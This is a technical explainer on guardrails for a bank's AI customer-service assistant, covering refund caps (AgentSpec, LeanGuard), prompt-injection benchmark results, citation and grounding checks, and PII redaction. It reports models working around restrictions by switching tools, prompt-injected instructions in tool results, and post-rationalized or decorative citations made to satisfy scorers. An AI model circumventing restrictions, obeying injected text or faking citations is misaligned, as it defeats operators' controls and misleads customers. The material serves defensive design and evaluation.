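The per-call limit blocks none of the refunds, so the customer receives $180. With the daily cap, the customer receives $60. A blocked refund does not count towards the total, so a later request for $40 would still pass.

The cap depends on several facts, and the model can safely supply only some of them.

| Fact | Where the check should get it |
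|---|---|
| Tool and amount | the tool call |
| Customer's identity | the login session |
| Owner of the account | the bank's account records |
| Whether the bank charged this fee and has not yet refunded it | the bank's ledger |
| Amount already refunded today | the bank's ledger |
| Today's date | the bank's own clock |

The check can take the amount from the model because the refund function uses the same number. If the model writes 60, the check tests 60 and the customer gets $60. The customer's identity should not come from the model, because a mistake or an attacker's text could then count the refund against someone else's total. AWS makes the same distinction, taking the user's identity from the login token and the amount from the tool's arguments.

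The profile also needs to define "today". Stripe, a payment company, starts every date-based period for limits on the cards it issues at midnight UTC, according to its *Spending controls* documentation. That is late afternoon in California. If the bank did the same, a Californian customer could get $100 back in the early afternoon and another $100 that evening.

Standard Cedar rules cannot express the daily cap from the tool call alone, because they apply only to the current request. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes an extension that also uses the recorded events of a session. HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, a repost of an AWS announcement, gives the example of a session budget that blocks a purchase even when it is under the individual limit. This is close to what the bank wants, but the budget covers a session rather than a day. A customer who opened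 a second session would start again from zero. Because a session in AWS's product expires after 24 hours without activity, a customer who wrote every day could carry the same total for a week. The bank therefore still needs the figure from its ledger.

Even the ledger can be out of date. If the model sends two refund calls at almost the same moment, both checks may read a total of $0 and allow $60 each. Stripe warns that its spending totals can lag by up to 30 seconds. To prevent this, the application can record a refund as pending before the refund function runs and count pending refunds in the total.

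### Approval by a person

The bank may not want to block every refund above the cap. It could instead require an employee to approve them. Asking the customer to confirm a refund protects against misunderstandings and against instructions hidden in a document, but it doesn't enforce the cap, because the customer wants the money.

Misra and colleagues distinguish three levels of authority. At the lowest, the model may only explain and recommend. At the next, it may propose limited actions for a person to approve. At the highest, it may propose actions within a predefined range, subject to fixed safety limits. A model's authority can shrink during an incident, for example when sensor data become unreliable, but it cannot grow just because the model's output states a need for more. Under a similar scheme, the bank's assistant might refund up to $100 on its own, propose refunds of up to $500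 to an employee, and only explain how to file a complaint for larger amounts. A persuasive account of the customer's hardship would not change which level applies to a request.

Shi and colleagues point out that asking the user about every tool call takes too much effort and removes the benefit of having an agent. People who see dozens of requests an hour also tend to approve them without reading them, so the bank should ask for approval only when an employee knows something that the rules don't cover.

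### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, gave these kinds of rule a common form with a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but a new colleague might have the same name. The rule therefore runs before every transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient isn't a family member. The bank's cap would look like this in AgentSpec:

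```
rule @refund_cap          # INVENTED EXAMPLE
trigger refund_fee
check
  refund_total_exceeds(100)
enforce
  stop
end
```

The trigger of an AgentSpec rule can be a planned action, a change in the environment or the end of a task. The check consists of predicates (functions that return true or false), and the rule fires only if all of them are true. AgentSpec can then stop the task, ask the user, run a predefined action, or tell the model which rule it violated and let it plan again. A call that matches no rule goes ahead, so an AgentSpec program works like a forbidden list.

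Most of the difficulty is in programming the predicate, `refund_total_exceeds`. An AgentSpec predicate receives the user's request and the agent's history, so the bank's developer would have to add the ledger lookup.

Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on a coding agent, a household robot and a self-driving system. The coding agent received instructions from 25 risk categories. In two categories, the programs it wrote did not contain the intended flaw. In the other 23, the rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs it tried to run, or 91%. Reviewers then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. With the rules on, the robot completed no hazardous tasks, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Evaluating the rules' predicates took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 25.4 seconds for a typical run of the coding agent.

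OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules, which stopped 87.26% of the risky code. Some rules covered only the files named in the examples and missed similar ones. Others were far too broad. When asked to prevent harmful pouring, the model banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A model asked to prevent excessive refunds could make either mistake, so a person should review its rules before they go live.

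### LeanGuard

A bug in AgentSpec's rule engine could let a forbidden call through even if the rule were right. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) remove that possibility for the component that decides whether a policy allows a call. They wrote that component in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs about programs.

For the bank's second $60 refund, LeanGuard intercepts the call before the refund function runs and treats everything in it as untrusted. An adapter, code written for the bank's systems, takes a snapshot of the relevant records and derives the facts the policy needs, such as the account's owner and the day's total. Text in a tool result never counts as evidence, so a note reading "the customer has already approved this" has no effect.

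LeanGuard evaluates the compiled policy. A permit places a call in an allowed class, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid prohibits the call.

```
allow  ⇔  at least one applicable permit holds
          and every applicable requirement holds
          and no applicable forbid holds
          and every relevant part evaluated without error
```

The last condition prevents a call from being allowed because data is missing. Suppose the bank allows refunds only to accounts that are not frozen, and an account's status is missing from the record. Carelessly written code might treat "frozen" as false, which makes "not frozen" true and allows the refund. LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and denies the call.

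Rules can also refer to the past through three operators. For the bank they might work as follows.

| Operator | Meaning | Possible rule at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| ONCE | a matching event happened earlier | the assistant has looked up this fee |
| PREVIOUS | the condition held at the last relevant event | the last event on this account was a lookup |
| SINCE | a condition has held continuously since some event | the customer has stayed logged in since the identity check |

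An author can limit each operator to a period of time and to events that involve the same customer, conversation or account. Without the second limit, looking up one customer's fee could satisfy the condition for refunding another customer's.

Sankar and colleagues define the meaning of a policy twice, once as the program that evaluates it and once as a set of formulas in temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events. They prove that the two definitions agree for every possible history, so any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy as the logic defines it. Lean checks the proofs when the developers build the policy, so no proof has to run during a customer's conversation. The proof rules out errors in the evaluator, such as mishandling SINCE, but not errors in the policy itself, such as the bank typing 1000 where it meant 100.

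LeanGuard also handles the two near-simultaneous refunds by recording a reservation, which counts against any quota, before an allowed call runs. If the outcome is unknown, for example because the bank's server timed out, the reservation stays and LeanGuard does not retry the call automatically. Each user confirmation works only once and applies to an exact action, with its arguments, the state of the records and the details the user saw, so confirming a $10 refund does not confirm a $60 one.

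When LeanGuard denies a call, it can simply refuse, or it can tell the model which rule the call violated and give a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm". Sankar and colleagues also built a repair search, which tries up to 32 small edits to the call and returns the first one it can prove the policy allows. In their example, an account has spent 60 of its 100 units and the agent tries to spend 70, so the search reduces this to 40. At the bank, the second $60 refund would become $40. The policy's author has to decide whether such an edit still does what the customer wanted, since a partial refund might not. LeanGuard does not yet use this search during live conversations.

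#### Results with simulated customers

The first benchmark, τ²-bench, gives an agent customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, with a written policy and a simulated customer. Sankar and colleagues turned the enforceable parts of the policies into 45 rules covering 43 tools, written in 583 lines of Lean. An LLM drafted the rules and people corrected them. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, then attempted 278 tasks each.

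| | No guardrail | Bare refusal | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks solved | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Episodes that a judge model flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Blocked calls | none | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later completed properly | not applicable | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

The zeros follow from the design, because LeanGuard's own policy defines which calls count as forbidden. The drop in solved tasks is more informative. With feedback, it is small enough to be chance, but most of it comes from retail, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0%. Retail, which includes refunds and order changes, is also the domain closest to the bank's.

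The blocked calls show why the source of each fact matters. Across both guarded versions, LeanGuard blocked 338 attempts to change something without the customer's confirmation and 268 calls on something the customer did not own. Many of these calls would have passed a check of only the tool's name and arguments.

Sankar and colleagues ran Progent on the same tasks. Forbidden calls took effect in 2.6% of episodes with Progent and 2.0% with no guardrail, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An LLM wrote Progent's policies, which limited the agent to the tools its task seemed to need, but most violations concerned the order of actions or the state of an account. LeanGuard's policy defined the violations, so the comparison favours LeanGuard. The result still suggests that restricting an agent to the right tools does not replace rules about when it may use them.

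Of 1,613 policy denials, 252 resulted from argument values, and the repair search found a provably allowed edit for only 88 of those, in a median of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of these 88 cases, the edit redirected a refund to the customer's original payment method.

#### Results under attack

The second benchmark, DTap, tests agents against prompt injection. In a direct attack, the malicious instruction is in the user's request, and in an indirect one it is in material the agent reads.

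| DTap, all models | No guardrail | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeed | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeed | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks solved | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The severe loss in the last row occurred mostly because Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change them, so any booking, trade or case note failed. In telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely require changes, the agents solved 75.3% of tasks with LeanGuard and 75.1% without it, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. That result doesn't transfer to the bank's assistant, which has to issue refunds. An attacker can try to trigger any refund that the policy allows.

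In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything. The harm was in the reply, which might misreport a bill or ask for card details under a false pretext. The bank would need its checks on the final output to catch these attacks.

The guarantee holds only if the written policy expresses what the bank intended, the adapter reports the bank's records correctly, and every tool call with consequences passes through LeanGuard, none of which the proof covers. It also depends on consent being recorded correctly. In the τ²-bench tests, a model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded an approval wrongly, and LeanGuard then allowed the call, as the policy required.

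### Other routes to the same result

A rule against `close_account` blocks only the tool with that name. The assistant can still close an account if it also has a general `update_account` tool that can set the account's status to "closed". Similarly, a cap on `refund_fee` does not count goodwill credits, which cost the bank as much as refunds. A model can get around a rule this way without an attacker, because it may respond to a refusal by trying the next tool that seems to fit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around a restriction to get what the restriction was meant to withhold.

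The bank can write the rule about a call's effect, because a list of forbidden tool names would miss the next tool added. In the DTap tests, each of 199 tools had a contract that described what a call would do, such as reading a record or placing a trade, and the permissions applied to those effects. At the bank, `refund_fee` and `goodwill_credit` would both have the effect "credit a customer at the bank's expense", so both would count toward a single cap.

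This works only if someone can state the effect in advance. LeanGuard blocked 5,792 calls on DTap because it could not determine what they would do. Almost half were general shell commands, which can do nearly anything, and another 835 were stock-market orders without a price. Many of these calls may have been harmless. The bank can avoid most of this problem by giving its assistant narrow tools such as `refund_fee`, whose effects are easy to write a rule about, instead of unrestricted database access, which makes writing such a rule nearly impossible.

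The bank also has to decide where to enforce the rule. A refund function that runs inside the bank's application would bypass AWS's gateway, which AWS presents as a checkpoint that the LLM can't circumvent. The ledger is a better place for the cap, because every credit has to appear there whichever tool requested it.

Stripe's *Issuing for agents* applies this idea to purchases. It shows how to give an agent a payment card with limits of, for example, $100 per purchase and $1,000 per month. Whether the agent finds the shop through a browser, a tool or its own code, each purchase with that card needs an authorization, and the limits apply at that step.

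A ledger can also check the total and post the credit in a single transaction, so two simultaneous refunds cannot both pass. But it has no record of the conversation, so it can't check whether the customer confirmed the refund or whether the assistant looked up the right fee first. The bank should therefore put the cap in the ledger and keep the rules about confirmation and the order of steps at the tool call, where the guardrail can still return a message to the model saying what is missing.

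## How can a profile require citations, and what does a passed check show?

When the bank's assistant tells a customer that the monthly fee is $10, it can end the sentence with a marker such as "[1]", which points to a passage from the bank's terms. The bank's profile blocks a fee statement that has no citation or whose grounding score is below 0.7. "Must cite" can mean four things.

| Condition | What can check it | How it could fail at the bank |
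|---|---|---|
| Presence: the statement has a citation | code | The sentence about the fee has no marker |
| Existence: the cited source is real | code | The marker is [7], but the application supplied only three passages |
| Support: the source backs the statement | a classifier, a judge model or a person | The passage is about late payments, not the monthly fee |
| Reliance: the model used the source to produce the statement | no check on the output | The model remembered "$10" from its training and attached a passage that happens to agree |

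At the bank, code can easily check existence by comparing the marker with the list of passages the application sent. On the open web, it has to request each address. Checking support requires comparing what the answer and the cited passage mean. Code can catch a figure that appears nowhere in the passage, but it would pass AWS's example, in which the answer gives the 23.99% late-payment charge as a transaction charge. Reliance depends on what happened inside the model, which can produce the same sentence and marker whether or not it used the passage.

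### Checking an answer statement by statement

Suppose the application retrieved three passages, which follow AWS's banking example, and the model wrote five statements.

```
PASSAGES
[1] There is no fee for opening a checking account. The monthly fee is $10.
[2] International transfers carry a 1% transaction charge.
[3] The charge for late payment of a credit-card bill is 23.99%.
```

ANSWER
1. Opening a checking account is free [1].
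2. The monthly fee is $10 [1].
3. International transfers cost 1% [2].
4. Credit-card transactions cost 23.99% [3].
5. Students pay no monthly fee.
```

The guardrail must first determine which statements need a citation. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) requires one for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because readers differ in what they find obvious. The main exceptions are remarks about the system itself and questions to the user. The bank's rule is less demanding because it covers only fees, but the guardrail still has to detect which statements are about fees. A pattern that matches amounts would miss statement 5, which contains no number.

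Other statements could never cite the bank's terms. For example, "You paid $10 on March 3" comes from the account lookup. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) handled the same problem in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* by labelling each claim as a guideline fact or a patient detail, and checking only the guideline facts against the guidelines. The bank could similarly check account details against the lookup result, mostly with code.

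Next, the guardrail splits the answer. Splitting by sentence is simple, but one sentence can contain two claims with different sources, and it is often unclear how much text a marker covers. The parser in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. *CiteFix* (2025) uses simple patterns to cut the text at each citation. Both methods leave statement 5 uncited in its current position, but would have treated [1] as its citation if the model had put it first.

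A stricter format avoids this ambiguity. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, told models to end every sentence with exactly one citation, or to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, declined 17% to 37% of the questions, depending on the dataset. Between 9% and 30% of the answers it gave did not follow the format. A larger model would probably comply more often, but a bank should measure how often its model breaks the format before blocking every badly formatted answer.

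A language model can split sentences further, into single claims, but each claim must then make sense on its own. For example, "It is free for students" is impossible to check until the model replaces "it" with "the monthly fee on a checking account".

The guardrail then scores whether each cited passage supports its statement. Here statements 1 to 3 pass, statement 4 fails for lack of support, and statement 5 fails for lack of a citation. The profile must specify whether the guardrail should block the answer, delete the two failed statements, request a new version from the model, or tell the customer that the assistant can't answer.

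### Citation recall and precision

Two measures summarise how well an answer cites its sources.

```
citation recall    = statements that their citations fully support
                     / statements that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their statement
                     / all citations
```

All five statements in the example need a citation, and citations support three of them, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Three of the answer's four citations support their statements, so precision is 3/4, or 75%. Both measures are necessary because each can miss a problem that the other detects. An answer with one well-cited sentence and nine uncited ones has 100% precision but 10% recall, while an answer that attaches every available passage to every sentence can have perfect recall but very low precision.

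Precision figures from different studies are not directly comparable because the studies judge citations differently. Suppose a statement says that opening an account is free and the monthly fee is $10, and each of two cited passages confirms one half. Liu and colleagues count both citations as correct because together they support the whole statement. They would not count a partly supporting citation if another citation already supported everything, but the annotation rules in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), the paper behind the widely used ALCE benchmark, do count it. According to *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), ALCE's automatic measure can treat two passages with the same information as irrelevant when a statement cites both.

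### Bedrock's grounding check

Amazon Bedrock's contextual grounding check needs a source, the customer's question and the model's response, so it runs only on the output. It scores the response separately for grounding in the source and for relevance, meaning whether it answers the question. AWS uses a source about bank fees to give examples of responses that are both grounded and relevant, only one of the two, or neither.

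| | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | Asked about checking-account fees, the assistant lists the $10 monthly fee and the transfer charges | Asked about checking-account charges, it gives the 23.99% charge for late card payments |
| **Ungrounded** | Asked for the credit card's transaction charge, it answers 23.99% | Asked about checking-account charges, it gives a $0.50 fee for brokerage trades |

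Each score has its own threshold. If the bank sets both at 0.7, a response that scores 0.9 for grounding and 0.6 for relevance fails. The bank can block failed responses or, with the setting `NONE` in AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilterConfig*, only record them. The source can have up to 100,000 characters, the question 1,000 and the response 5,000. A bank is most likely to hit the question limit, since an upset customer can easily write more than 1,000 characters.

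A long answer can pass the relevance check even if most of it is irrelevant, because Bedrock processes text in chunks and treats the whole response as relevant if one chunk is. When the application streams the answer, the customer may read an irrelevant response before Bedrock marks it as irrelevant.

The older version of the check, the Classic tier, can block a polite and accurate answer. The newer Standard tier allows for inferences and conversational phrasing, and scores differently worded answers with the same meaning more consistently. AWS suggests 0.7 as a starting threshold for conversational answers on the Standard tier. An update that leaves out the tier setting returns the guardrail to Classic. The bank's threshold would still be 0.7, but the same answer could get a different score.

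The most important limit for a citation rule is that Bedrock evaluates all the supplied sources together. Suppose the model had written "The monthly fee is $10 [3]". The citation is wrong because passage 3 is about late card payments, but the statement should still pass because passage 1 contains the $10 fee. Code would also confirm that the marker is present and passage 3 exists. The bank's current rule would therefore allow the sentence, but a customer who followed the citation would find nothing about a monthly fee.

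*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial share of agents' claims had support in pages the agents had retrieved but never cited. Passing Bedrock's check is good evidence that the supplied text as a whole supports the answer, but it is weak evidence that any particular citation supports its claim.

The bank can get closer to a citation check by calling Bedrock's `ApplyGuardrail` once for each cited statement, with only the cited passage as the source. This call evaluates text without running the model again. The example would need four calls, and the bank would have to choose its threshold again because single sentences may score differently from whole answers. Source passages skip Bedrock's other filters unless the developer also tags them for those filters.

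### Azure's groundedness detection

Microsoft's equivalent gives a yes-or-no result instead of two scores. *Groundedness detection* describes a fast mode for live applications and a slower reasoning mode that explains each problem. The developer chooses a domain, medical or generic, and a task, summarisation or question answering. According to the *Quickstart*, the response includes the share of the text that is ungrounded and the exact ungrounded words. The bank could use those words to delete statement 4 instead of blocking the whole answer. Microsoft limits the answer and the question to 7,500 characters each. The service supports only English but accepts text in other languages, so a bank with Spanish-speaking customers could get unreliable results without any error message.

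A preview feature also rewrites ungrounded text. In Microsoft's example, a customer asks for the current interest rate, the model answers 5%, and the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The service changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." This matches the source's figure but drops its date, which matters because the customer asked for the current rate. A bank should probably not let this feature edit answers about interest rates unless it also checks the date of the source.

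### How often citations fail

Early models often invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Web search has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents. Depending on the model, between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not load. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and probably never existed, though the archive may have missed some real pages.

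An automated link check can prevent most broken citation links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses, and the share of broken links fell from 4.9–16.0%, depending on the model, to under 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still broken. A guardrail should therefore remove broken links itself instead of relying on the model to act on the warning.

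Unsupported claims are much more common than invented sources. In 2023, Liu and colleagues had human annotators check the output of four AI search engines. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. More recent studies cover newer models, but none tests a closed document collection like a bank's.

Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models 130 research questions, retrieved the cited pages and had a judge model compare them with the claims. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported the claims in only 39% to 77% of cases. The parser applied one citation to several earlier sentences, which may have lowered these scores because some of those sentences may not have been meant to have a source.

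When the models could search more, with the limit on tool calls raised from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the cited pages were still on topic. The bank's assistant typically needs only a few passages per question, so the two-call results are probably closer to its situation.

The largest test, *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), covers ten models' answers to 11,200 questions from online expert communities. Of the 761,495 citations that could be evaluated, 30.6% seriously misrepresented the source, with rates for individual models ranging from 12.3% to 44.9%. Most citations were either fully supported or entirely unsupported.

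*OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tested answers to open biomedical questions, found many more cases of partial support than Seo and colleagues did. This may be because technical claims often combine several facts. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% supported the whole claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second judge model put the last figure at 10.6%. A profile has to state whether partial support passes. For fees it shouldn't, because "the monthly fee is $10, and students pay nothing" is misleading if only the first half is true.

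Small error rates add up over a whole answer. If each of five statements has an independent 10% chance of lacking support, 41% of answers contain at least one unsupported statement. Seo and colleagues observed the same effect in Claude Sonnet. It misrepresented the source in 13.1% of citations, but its answers averaged almost 13 citations, so 62.9% of answers had at least one such error. The effect also explains why results look much worse for whole answers than for statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 50% to 90% of answers from seven models were not fully supported, while about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported.

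### What to do with a statement that fails

The checks are sometimes wrong too. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each claim with passages from European treatment guidelines, and the system rewrote any claim that the guidelines seemed to contradict. The researchers reviewed all 606 flags by hand, and a physician confirmed each one they classed as a true error.

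| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A true error | 284 | 47% |
| A mistake by the checker | 235 | 39% |
| A claim that followed a different source | 50 | 8% |
| A claim that matched another version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

If a bank used a checker that performed like this one and blocked every flagged answer, about half of the flags would be wrong. The checker was also inconsistent. A single run found only 36% to 41% of the true errors. Three runs together found 71% to 80%, but running the check three times would also add false flags.

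Checking and rewriting reduced false content roughly tenfold, but 76 flagged claims remained in the final answers. Of these, 27 were correct and 49 were real errors, 17 of which the rewriting had introduced. A guardrail that has the model rewrite an answer should therefore check the whole new version, including the sentences that passed before.

Deletion can't introduce a new claim. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) tested a deletion filter on references that a model had extracted from 50 court judgments. The filter removed 29 of 31 invented references and 7 of 233 real ones, reducing the share of invented references from 11.7% to 0.9%. This was a relatively easy case because removing one reference from a list usually doesn't affect the others. In running text, deleting "unless your balance is below $500" after "there is no monthly fee" makes a correct answer wrong. The bank should delete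 only complete statements that no other statement depends on, and otherwise block the answer.

When a statement is right but its citation is wrong, the guardrail can replace the citation. *CiteFix* compares each statement with all the retrieved passages and cites the most similar ones, and can do this while the model is still writing. It cannot remove a statement that no passage supports. *AtomCite* (2026), which works on page references in long documents, can either correct the page or remove the claim. On a test set where only 34.3% of citations were right, it raised precision to 87–90% and kept about 92% of the correct claims.

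In the bank's example, the guardrail could ask for one new version, with a message that passage 3 concerns late payments and no passage mentions students. If the new version also failed, the assistant would decline to answer and offer the phone number. Declining is better than quoting a wrong fee, but the bank should count how often it happens.

### Whether the model used the source

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if the model was also given that document and the document causally affected the statement. A model can instead answer from memory and then look for a passage that seems to match, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The resulting citation may be correct without being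 faithful.

To detect this, Wallat and colleagues took a short phrase from an answer by Command R+, a model built for citing documents, added it to a passage that did not support the answer, and asked the question again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" does not support the answer on its own, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore it. Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

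Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on the smaller Qwen model and added a control without the copied phrase. For passages that the model had already cited elsewhere, it cited the altered version 79% to 90% of the time, but it also cited every one of them without the phrase, which casts doubt on the earlier 55%. The phrase did have an effect for relevant passages that the model had not cited. The model moved its citation to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set of web texts. In one case, it correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker, but after the researchers added four words to the plot of a Batman cartoon, it cited that plot instead of an article about Ledger.

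These results may overstate the problem. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage contains the claim's words, so the model may have just followed the instruction to answer from the passages. They also tested three models that developers had further trained with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, swapped parts of the model's internal state between the two runs, and measured how this changed its tendency to add a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than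 they had expected. The questions were short and nearly identical in form, so the finding may not extend to larger models or longer answers. It does show how a model can decide to cite a document by a partly separate process from the one that produces the answer.

A guardrail that reads only the output can't detect whether the model relied on the source it cites. For the bank, that is usually tolerable. If the current terms give the fee as $10, the customer gets the right answer and a citation that confirms it, even if the model produced the figure from its training data. If the model produces an old fee of $8, a good support check catches the mismatch. Whether the model relied on the source matters more in law and medicine, where Wallat and colleagues argue that complex documents make it hard to judge whether a source supports a claim.

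The bank can still test whether the assistant relies on the passages before launch, by changing the fee from $10 to $13 in a test copy of the terms. If the assistant still answers $10, it is ignoring the passage. An answer of $13 is useful evidence that it relies on the passage, but doesn't prove that it does so for every other question.

### Decorative citations

One objection to citation rules is that they encourage models and developers to add citations that only look like evidence. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) documents one such case in a system that writes fact-checking articles for a research competition. If an article mentions a source file without citing it, a final step adds a citation so that the automatic scorer will count it. According to the paper, this step does not check whether the source supports the sentence.

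When van Dort and Heuss amplified the parts of a model that promote citing, the model correctly cited relevant documents more often, but it also cited irrelevant ones slightly more often. A prompt that insists on citations might have the same effect, although they did not test that.

Averages are also easy to inflate. Suppose the model adds two trivial statements to the earlier answer, "The bank offers checking accounts [1]" and "Customers can make international transfers [2]". Both are true and supported. Recall rises from 60% to 71% and precision from 75% to 83%, but the answer still contains the wrong card charge and the unsupported claim about students. A profile that required 70% recall would block the original answer but allow the padded one.

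The objection therefore holds for rules that check only whether a citation is present or that set a minimum average. It is much weaker against a rule that tests every fee statement against its own citation, because a decorative citation fails that test. The model also needs to be allowed to say that the passages don't contain the answer. Otherwise, the rule encourages it to cite whichever passage comes closest.

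### A true citation to the wrong source

A statement can match its cited passage word for word and still mislead the customer. The passage might come from last year's terms, or from the terms for business accounts. The statement would still pass every check described so far, because the citation is present, the document exists and the passage fully supports the statement.

Seo and colleagues scored whether each web source was of a type that suited the subject. They rated 27.1% of citations unsuitable, for example when a model cited a personal blog on a medical question. The models that represented their sources most accurately often chose less suitable ones. Claude Haiku misrepresented 12.3% of its sources but drew 30.1% of its citations from unsuitable ones. GPT-5 misrepresented 42.3% of its sources and drew 8.0% of its citations from unsuitable ones. On one question about vitamin A in fish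 oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but some cited the US National Institutes of Health and others cited marketing blogs.

Because the bank controls its documents, it can label each one with a product, a customer group and the dates it applies. Code can then compare those labels with the customer's account. A new version of the citation rule could combine all the checks that can be run on the output.

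```yaml
# INVENTED EXAMPLE
fee_citation:
  applies_to: each statement about a fee, rate or charge in the final output
  presence: code, the statement has at least one citation
  existence: code, the application sent the cited passage with this request
  right_source: code, the passage applies today to this customer's product
  support: classifier, statement against its cited passages only, score >= 0.7
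  if_any_fails: regenerate once, then block
```

The `right_source` line depends on accurate labels. If nobody enters an end date for last year's fee schedule, the assistant can quote and cite it correctly and still give the customer the wrong fee.

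## How does redaction work, and what does it miss?

A guardrail redacts an answer by finding the sensitive spans (exact stretches of text) and replacing them. It can remove a full account number from an otherwise correct answer and send the rest, but the assistant has to rewrite an answer that quotes last year's fees.

Version 12 of the bank's profile redacts account numbers only in the final output. That keeps them out of the chat window, but by then the model has already received them, and so has the company that hosts it. To keep personal data from that company, the bank has to redact the customer's message before the model receives it. Take this one:

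```
I'm Nora Lind, 14 Cedar Street, Dayton. Why did account 4021775632
pay a $10 fee when my sister June pays nothing?
```

The bank wants to hide both names, the street address and the account number. It leaves the city in because a city alone doesn't identify anyone. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the city in, in its comparison of redaction designs.

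### Finding the sensitive text

A pattern for ten digits in a row finds the account number, but also any phone number typed without hyphens. A checksum can rule out most of those phone numbers. Suppose the last digit of the bank's account numbers is a check digit under the Luhn algorithm, which payment cards also use. Starting from the right, the code doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10.

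```
digits           4  0  2  1  7  7  5  6  3  2
after doubling   8  0  4  1  5  7  1  6  6  2    total 40, valid
```

About one random number in ten passes, so the checksum removes roughly 90% of the false matches. Jathanna (2026) gives the same figure for the checksum on US bank routing numbers in *SurrogateShield*, a system that redacts messages on the user's device. The checksum also causes misses. If Nora accidentally swaps the last two digits, the total is 39 and the guardrail lets the number through, although eight of its ten digits are still in the right place.

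Patterns can find many street addresses too, but names have no fixed format. Because Nora has logged in, the bank can search her message for the name, address and account number it has on record. Yashwant and colleagues use a similar rule for the name of the person a text is about. This kind of search is exact and takes little compute, but it doesn't cover her sister's details.

To find other people's names, the bank needs an entity recogniser, a model trained to label words as people, places or organisations. It uses the surrounding words to classify "June" as a person or a month. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction tool, combines a recogniser with patterns and checksums. An LLM can also find details with no typical format, such as an illness or a religion.

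| Method | Nora Lind | 14 Cedar Street | 4021775632 | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and checksum | miss | found | found | miss |
| Search for the customer's recorded details | found | found | found | miss |
| Entity recogniser | probably found | depends on its categories | probably a miss | probably found |
| LLM | probably found | probably found | probably found | probably found |

### Why a yes-or-no judge cannot redact

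Suppose the bank asks a judge model whether a message contains personal data, and the model correctly answers "yes". The guardrail can then block the whole message or let it through, but it can't redact the name without its position in the text, here characters 5 to 13. Umbraco, a website-management system, therefore offers redaction for word and pattern checks but not for judge models, according to its documentation, *Managing Guardrails*.

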